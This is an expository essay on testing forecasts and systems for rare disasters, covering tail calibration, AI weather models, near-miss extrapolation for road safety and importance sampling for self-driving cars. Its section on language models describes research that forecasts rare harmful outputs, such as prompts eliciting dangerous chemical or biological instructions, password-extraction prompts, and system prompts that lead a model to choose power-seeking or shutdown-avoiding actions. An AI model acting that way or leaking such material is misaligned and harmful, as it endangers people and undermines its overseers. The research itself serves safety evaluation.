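Brehmer and Strokorb's argument applies to every proper score. Suppose the original distribution is true, and blending in a small share λ of another distribution makes the forecast's score much worse. Now suppose the blend is true instead. Most cases would still come from the original distribution, and the original forecast would score much better on them than the blend would. The few remaining cases could not offset this advantage, so the original forecast would score better on average than the true one, which cannot happen under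 a proper score. When the original distribution is true, the difference in score can therefore be at most λ/(1 − λ) times a fixed number, and it vanishes as λ shrinks. The error in the tail does not vanish, because at high enough levels even a tiny share of a heavier tail is many times larger than the true tail.

Some questions about extremes can still be answered. The chance of exceeding one fixed level is an ordinary probability, and Brehmer and Strokorb note that practical users often need quantities of that less extreme kind. Using several scores at once does not help much. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) prove that if a collection of proper scores could always detect a tail that was too heavy, it would also give infinitely bad scores to forecasts whose tails were too light, making it useless for ranking imperfect forecasts.

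### Tail calibration

Allen and colleagues propose checking the tail directly, by choosing a high threshold and testing whether the forecasts were right about how often outcomes exceeded it and by how much.

For the frequency, they use the occurrence ratio:

number of outcomes above the threshold / sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding it.

A ratio above 1 means the forecasts gave extremes too little probability, and a ratio below 1 means they gave them too much. The first section's figures for heat records, 0.72 and 1.48, were occurrence ratios.

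The severity condition concerns only outcomes above the threshold. For each one, Allen and colleagues take the part of the forecast distribution above the threshold and calculate what share of it falls below the actual outcome. If the forecasts are right about severity, these shares spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a tenth of them should be above 0.9. A forecaster is tail calibrated if the occurrence ratio approaches 1 and the shares approach an even spread as the threshold rises.

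A forecaster can meet one condition without the other. If a controller's probabilities are ten times too high at every level above the threshold, it has the severity exactly right but an occurrence ratio of 0.1. Allen and colleagues describe a misinformed forecaster with the opposite problem. In a simplified version, half of all storms are mild and raise the water by an average of 1 metre, and half are severe and raise it by an average of 2 metres. The forecaster knows this but tosses a coin to decide which kind each storm is.

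The chance of a rise above 10 metres is 0.000045 in a mild storm and 0.0067 in a severe one. Since the forecaster calls half the storms severe, its average forecast is exactly right and its occurrence ratio is 1. But more than 99% of the rises above 10 metres happen in severe storms, and the forecaster calls half of those storms mild. For these it expects the water to go about 1 metre past the threshold, when the true average is 2 metres. As a result, about 21% of the shares are above 0.9, instead of 10%. In Allen and colleagues' version, storms come in every degree of severity, and the failure gets worse as the threshold rises, until almost every extreme lies near the top of its forecast.

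A forecast can be tail calibrated without being useful. If a forecaster gives the same long-run distribution before every storm, and that distribution is right, the forecasts are tail calibrated, but they can't be used to decide which night to open the gates.

### How many extremes the checks need

Allen and colleagues give no minimum number of outcomes above the threshold, which they call exceedances. They describe the choice of threshold as a compromise between reaching far enough into the tail and keeping enough data. Standard formulas for independent cases give a rough idea of what different numbers can show:

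| Exceedances | 95% interval if the measured occurrence ratio is 1 | Departure from an even spread needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 to 1.84 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.81 to 1.22 | 0.14 |
| 400 | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.07 |

The last column gives the largest difference between the observed and expected proportions below any given share, as measured by a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This difference is 0.125 for the coin-tossing forecaster. A difference of that size would need about 120 rises above 10 metres to be significant, and about 35,000 storms would produce that many.

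Ten exceedances are enough to catch a forecast that is ten times too high, but a record with no exceedances is nearly useless. After the dam's 40 quiet nights, the forecasts of 0.005 add up to 0.2, so the occurrence ratio is 0/0.2, or zero. A perfect forecaster would get the same result 82% of the time, so it is only weak evidence of exaggeration. The severity condition cannot be checked at all. The confidence intervals that Allen and colleagues suggest cannot be used either, because the estimated margin of error is zero when there are no exceedances. Resampling the data does not help, since every new sample would also contain no exceedances.

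Evaluators can lower the threshold for an extreme event until there are enough cases to score the forecasts. The check then covers smaller floods, and applying its result to the dam's failure requires an assumption about how the probability of a flood falls as its size increases.

### Rain in Europe and wind in Britain

Allen and colleagues tried their method on 81,548 one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 weather stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018. The forecasts came from an ensemble, a set of 51 simulations that represent the range of possible weather. The ensemble was badly calibrated for heavy rain, so they made two statistical corrections. One used a logistic distribution, a common choice for rain, and the other used a generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution, which comes from the statistics of maxima.

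Both corrections looked well calibrated overall, and the logistic one had a CRPS about 1% better. Anyone choosing by score would have picked it, but its tail was much too light. At thresholds of 10 and 15 millimetres, it failed the tests of both occurrence and severity with p-values of practically zero. The GEV correction did much better, and Allen and colleagues call it tail calibrated, but its p-values were mixed:

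| Threshold | Approximate share of past measurements below it | p-value, occurrence | p-value, severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 97% | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| 10 mm | 99% | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 15 mm | 99.5% | 0.04 | 0.83 |

A low p-value is evidence against calibration. By the usual 5% standard, the GEV correction failed one of the two tests at every threshold. However, the tests assume independent cases, and one storm can bring heavy rain to many stations on the same day, so the p-values may be too low. The study provides convincing evidence that the logistic tail was worse and that the CRPS did not show this, but less convincing evidence that the GEV tail was right.

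If ordinary training produces bad tails, developers could train for good ones. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, tried this with three kinds of model that forecast wind speeds at 124 British weather stations three days ahead. They defined an extreme as a wind above 12.5 metres per second, which about 2.5% of the training observations exceeded. None of the three kinds was tail calibrated after ordinary training with the CRPS. The researchers then trained the models again, adding either a direct penalty for tail miscalibration or the threshold-weighted CRPS. The table shows the changes on later data, where a minus sign is an improvement:

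| Model | Added to the training | Tail miscalibration | Overall miscalibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical model | Tail penalty | −65% | +187% | +4.8% |
| | Weighted score | −45% | +14% | +0.1% |
| Neural network | Tail penalty | −2% | +16% | +0.1% |
| | Weighted score | −49% | −10% | +0.1% |
| Generative model | Tail penalty | −57% | +42% | +1.0% |
| | Weighted score | −49% | −1% | +0.2% |

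The 187% increase is less alarming than it looks because the simple model was well calibrated overall to begin with, and in absolute terms its tail calibration improved by more than the rest worsened. The weighted score did better, roughly halving tail miscalibration in all three kinds of model while barely worsening the CRPS, even though it works poorly for testing a forecast on few data.

The researchers also trained the neural network 100 times on the same data, changing only the random elements of training. The 100 networks had nearly the same CRPS and overall calibration, but in the tail some were reasonably calibrated and others were badly wrong. A developer who picked the network with the best average score would in effect have picked its tail forecasts at random. Brehmer and Strokorb's result allows for such forecasts, and ordinary training produced them here by accident.

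A wind that blows 2.5% of the time is too common to count as a rare emergency. The researchers wanted to use higher thresholds but did not have enough data.

### AI weather models and events beyond their data

AI weather models learn from decades of past weather, so they might fail when the weather is more extreme than anything in that record. To test this, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained versions of an AI model without cyclones of Category 3 or above, then tested them on Category 5 storms, the strongest kind (*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, 2025). All the versions were about equally good at forecasting global weather. The version trained without strong cyclones from anywhere could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately, but versions that lacked them from only one ocean basin kept some skill in that basin. So a model may be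 able to forecast an event that is new to a region if it has learned from similar events elsewhere, but its average score does not show whether it has learned from them.

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues compared AI and physics-based forecasts of record-breaking temperatures and winds around the world. They found that the AI models underestimated both how often records were broken and by how much, especially for heat.

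The heat-record study by Wessel and colleagues, introduced in the first section, is partly a reply. They argue that the comparison was unfair because most of the AI models gave a single forecast, which their training made an average of the possible outcomes, and averaging smooths out extremes. The physics-based forecast was a single simulation, which can overshoot or undershoot. Looking only at days when a record fell favours the forecast that sometimes overshoots, which is the forecaster's dilemma again. On those days, the single simulation was hotter than the average of the physics-based ensemble more than 80% of the time, so it had a smaller error on records without being a better forecast.

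Wessel and colleagues compared forecasts that gave probabilities, and they graded every case, whether or not a record fell. Three days ahead, the Brier scores of two AI models for heat records were 21% and 24% better than that of the physics-based ensemble. A statistical correction improved the ensemble's score by only 14%. They also counted how often a record was hotter than every simulation in an ensemble:

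| Forecast | Records hotter than every simulation |
|---|---|
| Physics-based ensemble | 39–45% |
| The same, with statistical correction | 9–16% |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 9–17% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 11–21% |

By this count, the corrected ensemble is as good as the AI models. But the count includes only records that happened, so it leaves out false alarms. The corrected ensemble predicted far too many records, as its occurrence ratio of 0.72 shows.

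The reply is persuasive about heat, but it covers only 2022. It counts a temperature as a record if no temperature for the same place, month and hour between 1979 and 2017 was as high. Many such temperatures would be ordinary elsewhere, so an AI model could have learned about them from other places.

Cyclones are a harder test. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) evaluated forecasts of 178 cyclones from the same two AI models, under their research names FGN and GenCast, and from a third, FourCastNet 3. On 41 storms from 2025, FGN forecast the storm's position better than the physics-based ensemble about 90% of the time, and GenCast did so 78% of the time. But both tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average.

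The training data may be part of the problem. The AI models learned mainly from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that understates cyclone winds. Developers then trained FGN and GenCast further on data with stronger winds, but the two models still forecast intensities close to those in ERA5. If a forecasting model is trained on records that understate extremes, its forecasts may understate them too, and testing it against the same records would not reveal the error.

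*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather, an earlier AI model, predicted cyclone tracks better overall than physics-based models between 2020 and 2024, but did worse than they did on the rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

These cyclone studies are also subject to the forecaster's dilemma, because they select storms that did form or turn. A model that predicted too many cyclones would score no worse on such a test. Chalumeau and colleagues acknowledge that checking the forecast chance of a cyclone would also require cases in which none occurred, which they leave out.

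## Can near misses be used to estimate the chance of disaster?

Evaluators who lower the threshold get more cases to check, but they still have to use the smaller events to estimate the chance of a disaster. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest or smallest values in a set of data, gives them a formula for doing so. Engineers first used it to work out what forces a structure would have to withstand over a long life. For example, they can use a few decades of sea-level records to estimate how often the sea will come over a wall it has not yet reached.

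Road-safety researchers apply the same theory to near misses, events that nearly caused harm. If they measure how close each near miss came to a crash, they may be able to estimate how often crashes happen, even from data that contain none. Songchitruksa proposed this in a 2004 doctoral thesis at Purdue University, *Innovative Non-Crash-Based Safety Estimation*, because crashes are rare, partly random and inconsistently reported. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) describes a follow-up study from 2006, in which Songchitruksa and Andrew Tarko related right-angle crashes at city intersections to how narrowly vehicles had missed each other there. Another Purdue report, *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, found a significant relationship between the number of narrow misses and the number of crashes. This relationship helps identify the more dangerous intersections. Estimating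 the number of crashes is harder, and the estimate depends on how researchers measure closeness.

### How close was it?

The Purdue researchers used post-encroachment time, the time between one vehicle leaving a patch of road and another entering it. A more common measure is time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if both kept the same speed and direction. A third measure is the brake threat number, the braking needed to avoid a crash divided by the car's maximum braking. When this number exceeds 1, braking can no longer prevent the crash.

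These measures can disagree. Suppose two cars are approaching a stationary vehicle, and each can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared:

| Speed | Distance | Time to collision | Braking needed | Brake threat number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 20 m | 2 s | 2.5 m/s² | 0.31 |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 2 s | 5 m/s² | 0.63 |

The faster car is in more danger, even though both cars have the same time to collision. If both drivers wait another second before braking, only the slower car can still stop in time.

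### The peaks-over-threshold method

Once researchers have chosen a measure, most of them use a method called peaks over threshold:

1. Take the closest moment of each encounter, on a scale where higher numbers are worse. For time to collision, this means adding a minus sign, so that a miss by 1.5 seconds becomes −1.5 and contact is 0.
2. Choose a threshold and keep only the encounters beyond it. These are the near misses.
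3. Work out how far each near miss went past the threshold, and fit a generalized Pareto distribution to these excesses.
4. Use the fitted curve to calculate the chance that an excess is large enough to reach contact.
5. Multiply that chance by the number of near misses in a year, or in a million miles.

The generalized Pareto distribution gives the chance that a near miss goes more than y beyond the threshold as

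(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ, in the same units as the closeness measure, describes how far near misses typically go past the threshold. The shape ξ describes how quickly the chance shrinks further out. If ξ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), and every extra unit cuts the chance by the same factor. If ξ is positive, the chance shrinks more slowly, so extreme events are relatively common. If ξ is negative, the chance reaches zero at a distance of σ/|ξ| past the threshold.

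The formula is justified by a theorem that, for a wide range of distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. The theorem does not give a value for that threshold. A low threshold includes ordinary driving, which may not follow the formula, while a high one leaves few near misses to fit. Analysts usually try several thresholds and look for a range over which the fitted shape stays steady. Åsljung (2022), in *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, says that finding a good threshold is difficult and often relies on experience.

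### A small change in shape

Suppose the scale is 1 and a crash happens 7 units beyond the threshold. The answer then depends on the shape:

| Shape ξ | Near misses in 100 that go past 2 units | Chance that a near miss is a crash | Near misses per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 19 | 0.0126 | 80 |
| 0 | 14 | 0.0009 | 1,100 |
| −0.1 | 11 | 0.000006 | 170,000 |
| −0.2 | 8 | 0 | No crash is possible |

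At an excess of 2 units, where there are plenty of data, the four curves are hard to tell apart. At 7 units, they range from one crash in every 80 near misses to no crashes at all, because the curve with a shape of −0.2 ends at 5 units.

When someone fits both scale and shape to n independent near misses, the standard error of the shape is about (1 + ξ)/√n. From this one can work out roughly how many near misses would give an 80% chance of telling two shapes apart at the usual 5% significance level:

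| Shapes | Near misses needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0 | 220 |
| 0 and −0.1 | 740 |
| −0.1 and −0.2 | 590 |

A dam with five severe storms a year would take 44 years to produce 220 near misses, even if every storm counted as one.

The estimate is rough even when the formula is exactly right. If the true shape is 0, a fit to 400 near misses puts the chance of a crash within a factor of about six either way, and a fit to 1,600 puts it within a factor of 2.5. Counting crashes would take only about three times as many near misses as extrapolating to be equally precise, but the difference grows as crashes become rarer. If a crash happened 14 units out instead of 7, counting would take about 170 times as many. Extrapolating is therefore most useful for very rare events, where its estimates are also hardest to check.

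### Checks against real crashes

*Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory* (Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson, 2017) tests the extrapolation on 250,000 kilometres of real-world driving by human test drivers. It estimates the rate of rear-end collisions from near misses and finds the estimate reasonable compared with crash statistics. However, there were two ways to fit the curve, and the one that used only a few of the most extreme events made the test drivers appear significantly safer than the average human. The paper attributes this to their training. That may be right, but the explanation was made after the fact, and a curve with too light a tail would have produced the same result.

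The same team found in *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation*, also from 2017, that the choice of closeness measure significantly affects the conclusions. Measures tied to the point where a crash becomes unavoidable, such as the brake threat number, gave more credible estimates than measures tied to the crash itself, such as time to collision. In later simulations of cars cutting in, Åsljung found that the same measure counted only a quarter as many failures when it was calculated after the event, with the other car's movements known, as when those movements had to be predicted. A closeness measure that relies on such predictions is itself a kind of harm forecast, and it can raise false alarms.

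*Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues, 2026) has since applied the brake threat number to field data from Volvo cars to estimate the average time between failures, with confidence intervals. The intervals account for the uncertainty from having few near misses, but checking whether crashes follow the curve fitted to those near misses requires crash counts.

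Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, did have crash counts. They simulated traffic at five intersections with traffic lights in Leeds, in England, using a machine-learning model of human driving trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries. They ran five simulated hours for each intersection, extrapolated from time to collision, and compared the results with police-reported crashes from 2021 to 2023. The table gives crashes per year for four of the intersections:

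| Intersection | Police reports (95% interval) | Each hour fitted separately, then averaged | All five hours fitted together |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1.00 (0.21 to 2.92) | 1.79 | 0.01 |
| c | 0.67 (0.08 to 2.41) | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| d | 2.67 (1.15 to 5.25) | 4.25 | 2.11 |
| e | 0.33 (0.01 to 1.86) | 0.49 | 0.04 |

The estimates from the separate fits fell within the police interval at all five intersections. Those from an older, rule-based traffic model fell outside it at all five, and most of that model's fitted shape parameters were below −1, where the usual fitting method is unreliable. Earlier successful studies had adjusted their models to the intersections they studied. Liu and colleagues did not adjust the older model to the Leeds intersections because they wanted a method that would work for roads not yet built.

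Getting all five predictions right is weaker evidence than it seems. The intervals are wide because they rest on only 17 crashes, and a guess of 1.5 crashes a year for every intersection would also have been right all five times. Fitting the same five hours together changed the prediction for intersection b from 1.79 crashes a year to 0.01. At intersection c, near misses were counted from 1.5 seconds before contact, but the fitted curve ended about 0.2 seconds short of contact. The curve therefore implied that a crash was impossible, although the police had recorded two in three years.

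The yearly figures are also calculated as if all 8,760 hours of the year were weekday morning rush hours. The published formula scales up by the number of hours observed, whereas step 5 above would use the number of near misses. The study is decent evidence that realistic simulated drivers produce more useful near misses than rule-based ones, but weak evidence that the extrapolated rates are right.

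### Rare failures of language models

Developers of language models have a similar problem to car makers. They test a model on perhaps a thousand queries before releasing it to people who will send it billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, treats each test query as a possible near miss. It measures closeness by the elicitation probability, the chance that a given query leads to a given bad behaviour. Even if a model refuses two dangerous requests every time a tester tries them, the one that would succeed once in 1,000 attempts is a nearer miss than the one that would succeed once in a billion.

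The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and takes the ten highest scores in the test. It then fits a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of how rare such a score is, and extends the line to the number of queries expected after release. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| One query in | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00000001 |
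| 1,000 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 0.1 (forecast) |

The exponent halves with each row, from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴, 10⁻² and 10⁻¹. A tester with 1,000 queries would have seen none with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, yet could forecast that the worst of 100,000 queries would succeed one time in ten. Assuming a straight line on this scale means assuming that the shape parameter in the generalized Pareto formula is exactly 0.

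Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these and checked them against as many as 90,000 others. In a second experiment, they wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a model for a particular job. They then checked how often these led the model to choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, in multiple-choice questions. They compared their method with fitting a bell curve to all the scores:

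| Forecast | Average error, top ten scores | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, dangerous requests | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of dangerous requests above a set probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts leading to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The errors are in orders of magnitude, so 1.7 means being wrong by a factor of about 50. The bell curve did worse than the top-ten method on every row because it is fitted mostly to ordinary queries, while the answer depends on the extreme ones. It also underestimated the highest elicitation probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the top-ten method.

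The forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. If the 72% and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of these errors involved very small probabilities, and in absolute terms the average errors were all below 0.02. An error of 0.02 would be acceptable to someone who only needs to know whether a query works half the time, but it is 20 times the dam's action threshold.

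Most of these tests measured the probability that a model would produce one particular sentence, because that takes little compute to calculate. A smaller test counted any answer that contained a key term, which requires sampling many answers to each query. Its average error for the highest probability was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to measure small elicitation probabilities with fewer samples, by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correcting for the change. This method can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

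Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, and the later set was at most 1,000 times larger. Their results are therefore evidence about what happens when the number of queries grows, but not about what happens when people start asking for different things.

### Disasters with causes of their own

All these methods assume that a disaster is a more extreme version of a near miss, but critics object that the two may have different causes. Most near misses on the road probably involve drivers who notice the danger late and brake hard. A driver who has fallen asleep does not brake, and may crash without ever having had a near miss.

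Suppose that dangerous encounters among alert drivers have a shape of −0.1, so that 6 in a million end in a crash, as in the earlier example. Suppose also that in 1 dangerous encounter in 1,000 the driver is asleep and always crashes. The true chance of a crash is then about 170 times the estimate from the curve. A sample of 400 encounters would have a 67% chance of containing no sleeping drivers, in which case nothing in it would show that the estimate was wrong. Collecting more near misses from alert drivers would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

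*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) makes a related criticism of traffic research. Many encounters with less than 1.5 seconds to collision end safely, and researchers do not agree on how short a time counts as dangerous. The paper concludes that near-miss measures are reliable for ranking situations by severity but not for estimating absolute risk, and that extreme-value theory adds hard-to-verify assumptions about the tail of the distribution.

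The Leeds simulations provide some evidence for the objection. The machine-learning model produced crashes as well as near misses, so Liu and colleagues could count the crashes directly. Every intersection had either no crashes or far too many. The worst had 27 in five simulated hours, equivalent to 47,304 a year. The model had learned from many near misses but hardly any crashes, so Liu and colleagues think it could imitate how people get into and out of danger, but not how they fail to get out.

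Schwarzer and Niekum (*Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, 2026) tested the objection on language models. They gave a model a secret password and a set of prompts designed to extract it. Only 0.32% of the prompts belonged to an especially effective kind, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, while a later set of 891 usually contained at least one. As they intended, the forecast was too low. They then used the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, to forecast the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. It underestimated that chance for the worst prompt in all eleven models. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the errors were more often overestimates, so a developer cannot correct the forecasts by always adjusting them in the same direction.

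Jones and colleagues, who defend the method, point out that the alternatives also rest on assumptions. Testers who search for the worst possible query may find one too rare to matter, or miss a common one because they searched in the wrong place. Jones and colleagues also suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release, so that the data include new kinds of query as users invent them. This helps if the new kinds produce near misses before a disaster.

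For cars, Åsljung proposes designing measures that register danger from every cause. In *TRUST-ME*, the final report on the Volvo and Chalmers project, Nilsson, Åsljung and Fredriksson (2018) accept that their results cover only rear-end collisions. A complete assessment would need measures for every type of crash, and equal values would have to mean equal danger in different situations. The measures might then register a sleeping driver when the car drifts out of its lane, well before a crash.

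The reply is most convincing when the near miss and the disaster are different levels of the same physical quantity. If the dam can fail only when water comes over the top, every night of high water helps in estimating the chance of failure. But if the dam can also fail through a crack in its foundations, the water level may give no warning of this, and the controller needs a separate forecast for that kind of failure.

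Schwarzer and Niekum instead change the model. They argue that if common inputs carry little information about rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only common inputs can succeed. They therefore trained models so that the worst failures fell closer to the forecast line, using a training method that also discouraged increases in risk. In the password game, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold and made the worst leaks much less likely. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version that barely changed the model reduced the error about threefold. But the training sets were large enough to include the rare, dangerous kinds of prompt, and the new test sets contained only kinds that were also in the training sets. The technique can make a known type of rare failure easier to forecast, but there is no evidence yet that it works for a type that nobody thought to include in training.

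## Can simulated emergencies replace real ones?

Near misses help only if they share their causes with disasters, and they can be scarce too. Developers can instead simulate emergencies, as the engineers at Sizewell B did when they tested their reactor protection software. A simulator can produce any number of emergencies, including kinds that have never happened, without hurting anyone. But the results depend on how well the simulator represents the world, which is also hard to check when real emergencies are rare.

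### Why plain simulation is slow

The obvious method is to simulate ordinary driving and count the crashes. Suppose a car crashes once every 5 million trips on average. Estimating that rate to within about 20% takes roughly 100 crashes, and therefore about 500 million trips. If a computer needs a minute to simulate each trip, it will take about 950 years, and nearly all of that time will go to trips without a crash.

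### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous cases more common in the simulator than they are in reality, then gives each of them less weight to compensate. If p(x) is the real probability of a case x, and q(x) is the probability with which the simulator produces it, the weight is

w(x) = p(x) / q(x).

After N runs, the estimated probability of failure is

(1/N) × Σ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ),

where f(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ended in a failure and 0 if it did not. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, give the short proof that this is right on average. The simulator produces case x with probability q(x), and each time the case counts for p(x)/q(x), so its average contribution is q(x) × p(x)/q(x), which is just p(x).

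For example, suppose that another driver cuts in dangerously close on 1 trip in 100,000, and that all crashes happen in such cut-ins. The simulator includes a cut-in on half of its trips, so each one has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. In 10,000 runs there will be about 5,000 cut-ins. If 1 in 50 of them ends in a crash, that makes 100 crashes, and the estimate is

100 × 0.00002 / 10,000 = 0.0000002,

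or 2 crashes per 10 million trips. These 10,000 runs are as precise as 500 million ordinary ones, and the same computer would finish them in a week.

The other half of the runs are ordinary trips, each with a weight of about 2. Without them, the simulator would never produce a crash unrelated to a cut-in. Dietrich and colleagues recommend always drawing a fixed share of the runs from the real distribution, which is called defensive importance sampling. If that share is a half, no weight can exceed 2. Without a fixed share, a case that the simulator almost never produces could have an enormous weight, and the estimate would jump whenever one turned up.

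### What more runs cannot fix

The figure of 1 crash in 50 cut-ins comes from the simulator. Perhaps real brakes respond later than simulated ones, or the real camera is slower to recognise the other car, and real cut-ins end in a crash 1 time in 5. The true rate is then 20 crashes per 10 million trips, ten times the estimate. Running the simulator for longer does not reveal the error:

| Simulated trips | Estimated crashes per 10 million trips | 95% interval |
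|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 1.96 to 2.04 |
| True rate | 20 | |

The interval covers only random variation between simulator runs. A developer who relied on it would grow more confident in the wrong answer as they ran more simulations. The assumed frequency of cut-ins can also be wrong. If they actually happen on 1 trip in 10,000, that error alone makes the estimate ten times too low.

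Importance sampling at least splits one tiny probability into two larger ones that are easier to check. If real cut-ins ended in a crash 1 time in 5, 14 in a row without a crash would happen less than 5% of the time. A fleet would meet 14 cut-ins in about 1.4 million trips. Showing that the crash rate is no higher than the simulator's 1 in 50 would take about 150 crash-free cut-ins, or 15 million trips. A big taxi fleet could make that many trips.

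### The curse of rarity

Unlike a single cut-in, a simulated trip may involve dozens of vehicles, each making many choices. The trip's weight is the product of the weights of all those choices. A trip with 100 choices has a weight of about 14,000 if each choice has a weight of 1.1, and about 0.00003 if each has a weight of 0.9. A few trips can therefore dominate the estimate. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) says this is why many methods handle only short scenes with few moving objects.

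One solution is to train a neural network to decide which vehicles should do something dangerous and when. But the network has to learn this from driving data in which dangerous moments are extremely rare, a difficulty Liu and Feng call the curse of rarity. They argue that it comes from rarity combined with a vast number of variables, regardless of the shape of the probability distribution's tail.

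Their theorem concerns how neural networks learn. At each step, training averages the adjustments computed from a batch of examples. Suppose the adjustments from ordinary examples are pure noise that averages out to zero. Leaving them out does not change the adjustment on average, but makes it vary much less from batch to batch. If critical events make up a fraction P of the data, and their adjustments are typically as large as the ordinary ones, keeping the ordinary examples multiplies the variance by at least 1/P, which is a million for events that occur once in a million examples. The problem also gets worse as cars become safer, because there are fewer dangerous moments to learn from.

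The two assumptions are strong. Liu and Feng think the equal-size assumption is most plausible at the start of training, and they say neither has to hold exactly. The theorem also requires that someone can tell critical moments from ordinary ones, which they admit is difficult.

The theorem explains a method the same researchers had already published in *Nature*. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues removed the uneventful moments from the training data and trained a network on the rest to control the surrounding traffic. The simulated drivers behaved normally most of the time but made dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments, and weights corrected for the difference. Changing only a few choices also keeps the weights from growing too large as they multiply.

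The method made testing between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster, so a few thousand to a few hundred thousand miles could replace the hundreds of millions needed on real roads. The team also tried it with a real car on highway and urban test tracks, using augmented reality to add virtual traffic. Michigan Engineering (2023), the news site of the college where much of the work was done, presented it as a way to make testing much cheaper. The speed-up addresses only sampling error, so the result still depends on how well the virtual drivers represent real ones.

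### More realistic crashes

Simulated drivers have often been unrealistic just before a crash. The Leeds traffic simulation described in the previous section produced far too many crashes, apparently because its model's training data contained hardly any. Generators designed to produce crashes can also make drivers behave unrealistically. Real drivers usually brake before a collision, but in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that the other vehicles in two earlier generators mostly kept accelerating into it.

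Their own system, CrashSim, starts from a recorded traffic scene. A model that can interpret images and text picks out a vehicle that could cause trouble. CrashSim then finds a similar crash in a small library of reconstructed real crashes, and uses that crash's timing and movements to guide a traffic generator trained on ordinary driving. This avoids training a generator on crashes, which have too few complete records.

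The researchers divided each crash into stages and measured how much of it consisted of an emergency response, such as braking:

| Source of the crashes | Share taken up by emergency response |
|---|---|
| Real crashes | 32% |
| CrashSim | 22% |
| CrashSim without the library of real crashes | 12% |

The library closed half of the gap. Matching the real mix of crash types would then have required moving about 9% of the simulated crashes into other categories. But if simulated drivers still respond too little, the simulator will probably turn some near misses into crashes. The library also contains only human drivers' crashes, which may not include the kinds that automated cars cause.

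Peng and colleagues used CrashSim to build a set of more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes, then tested five automated driving systems on it. The systems' overall scores differed by only 0.08 on a normalised scale in ordinary scenes, but by 0.58 in the dangerous ones. The results are useful for choosing between systems, but they don't measure how often any of them would crash on the road, because the researchers deliberately filled the set with dangerous scenes.

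### Searching for failures

Many simulation tests aim to find failures so that developers can fix them, rather than to estimate a rate. Engineers call this falsification. For example, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation as Evolution*, start with a model of normal traffic and identify the few vehicles whose behaviour could change the situation most. They then steer those vehicles towards a collision, with a penalty for departing too far from normal driving. Their method beat the best competing one at finding collisions, by 9% on one set of driving scenes and by up to 21% on another. Training the driving system on these failures made it more robust.

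A search like this can find a dangerous fault in an afternoon, but the number of failures it finds depends on how good the search is. In *SimFusion* (2026), a crude, fast simulator ran the most tests but found the fewest failures, while a detailed, slow one ran far fewer tests and found more. A third method used a statistical model to predict which tests were worth running. It ran about as many tests as the crude simulator and found up to 12 times as many failures. Treating these counts as failure rates would lead to very different conclusions about how dangerous the system was, depending on the method.

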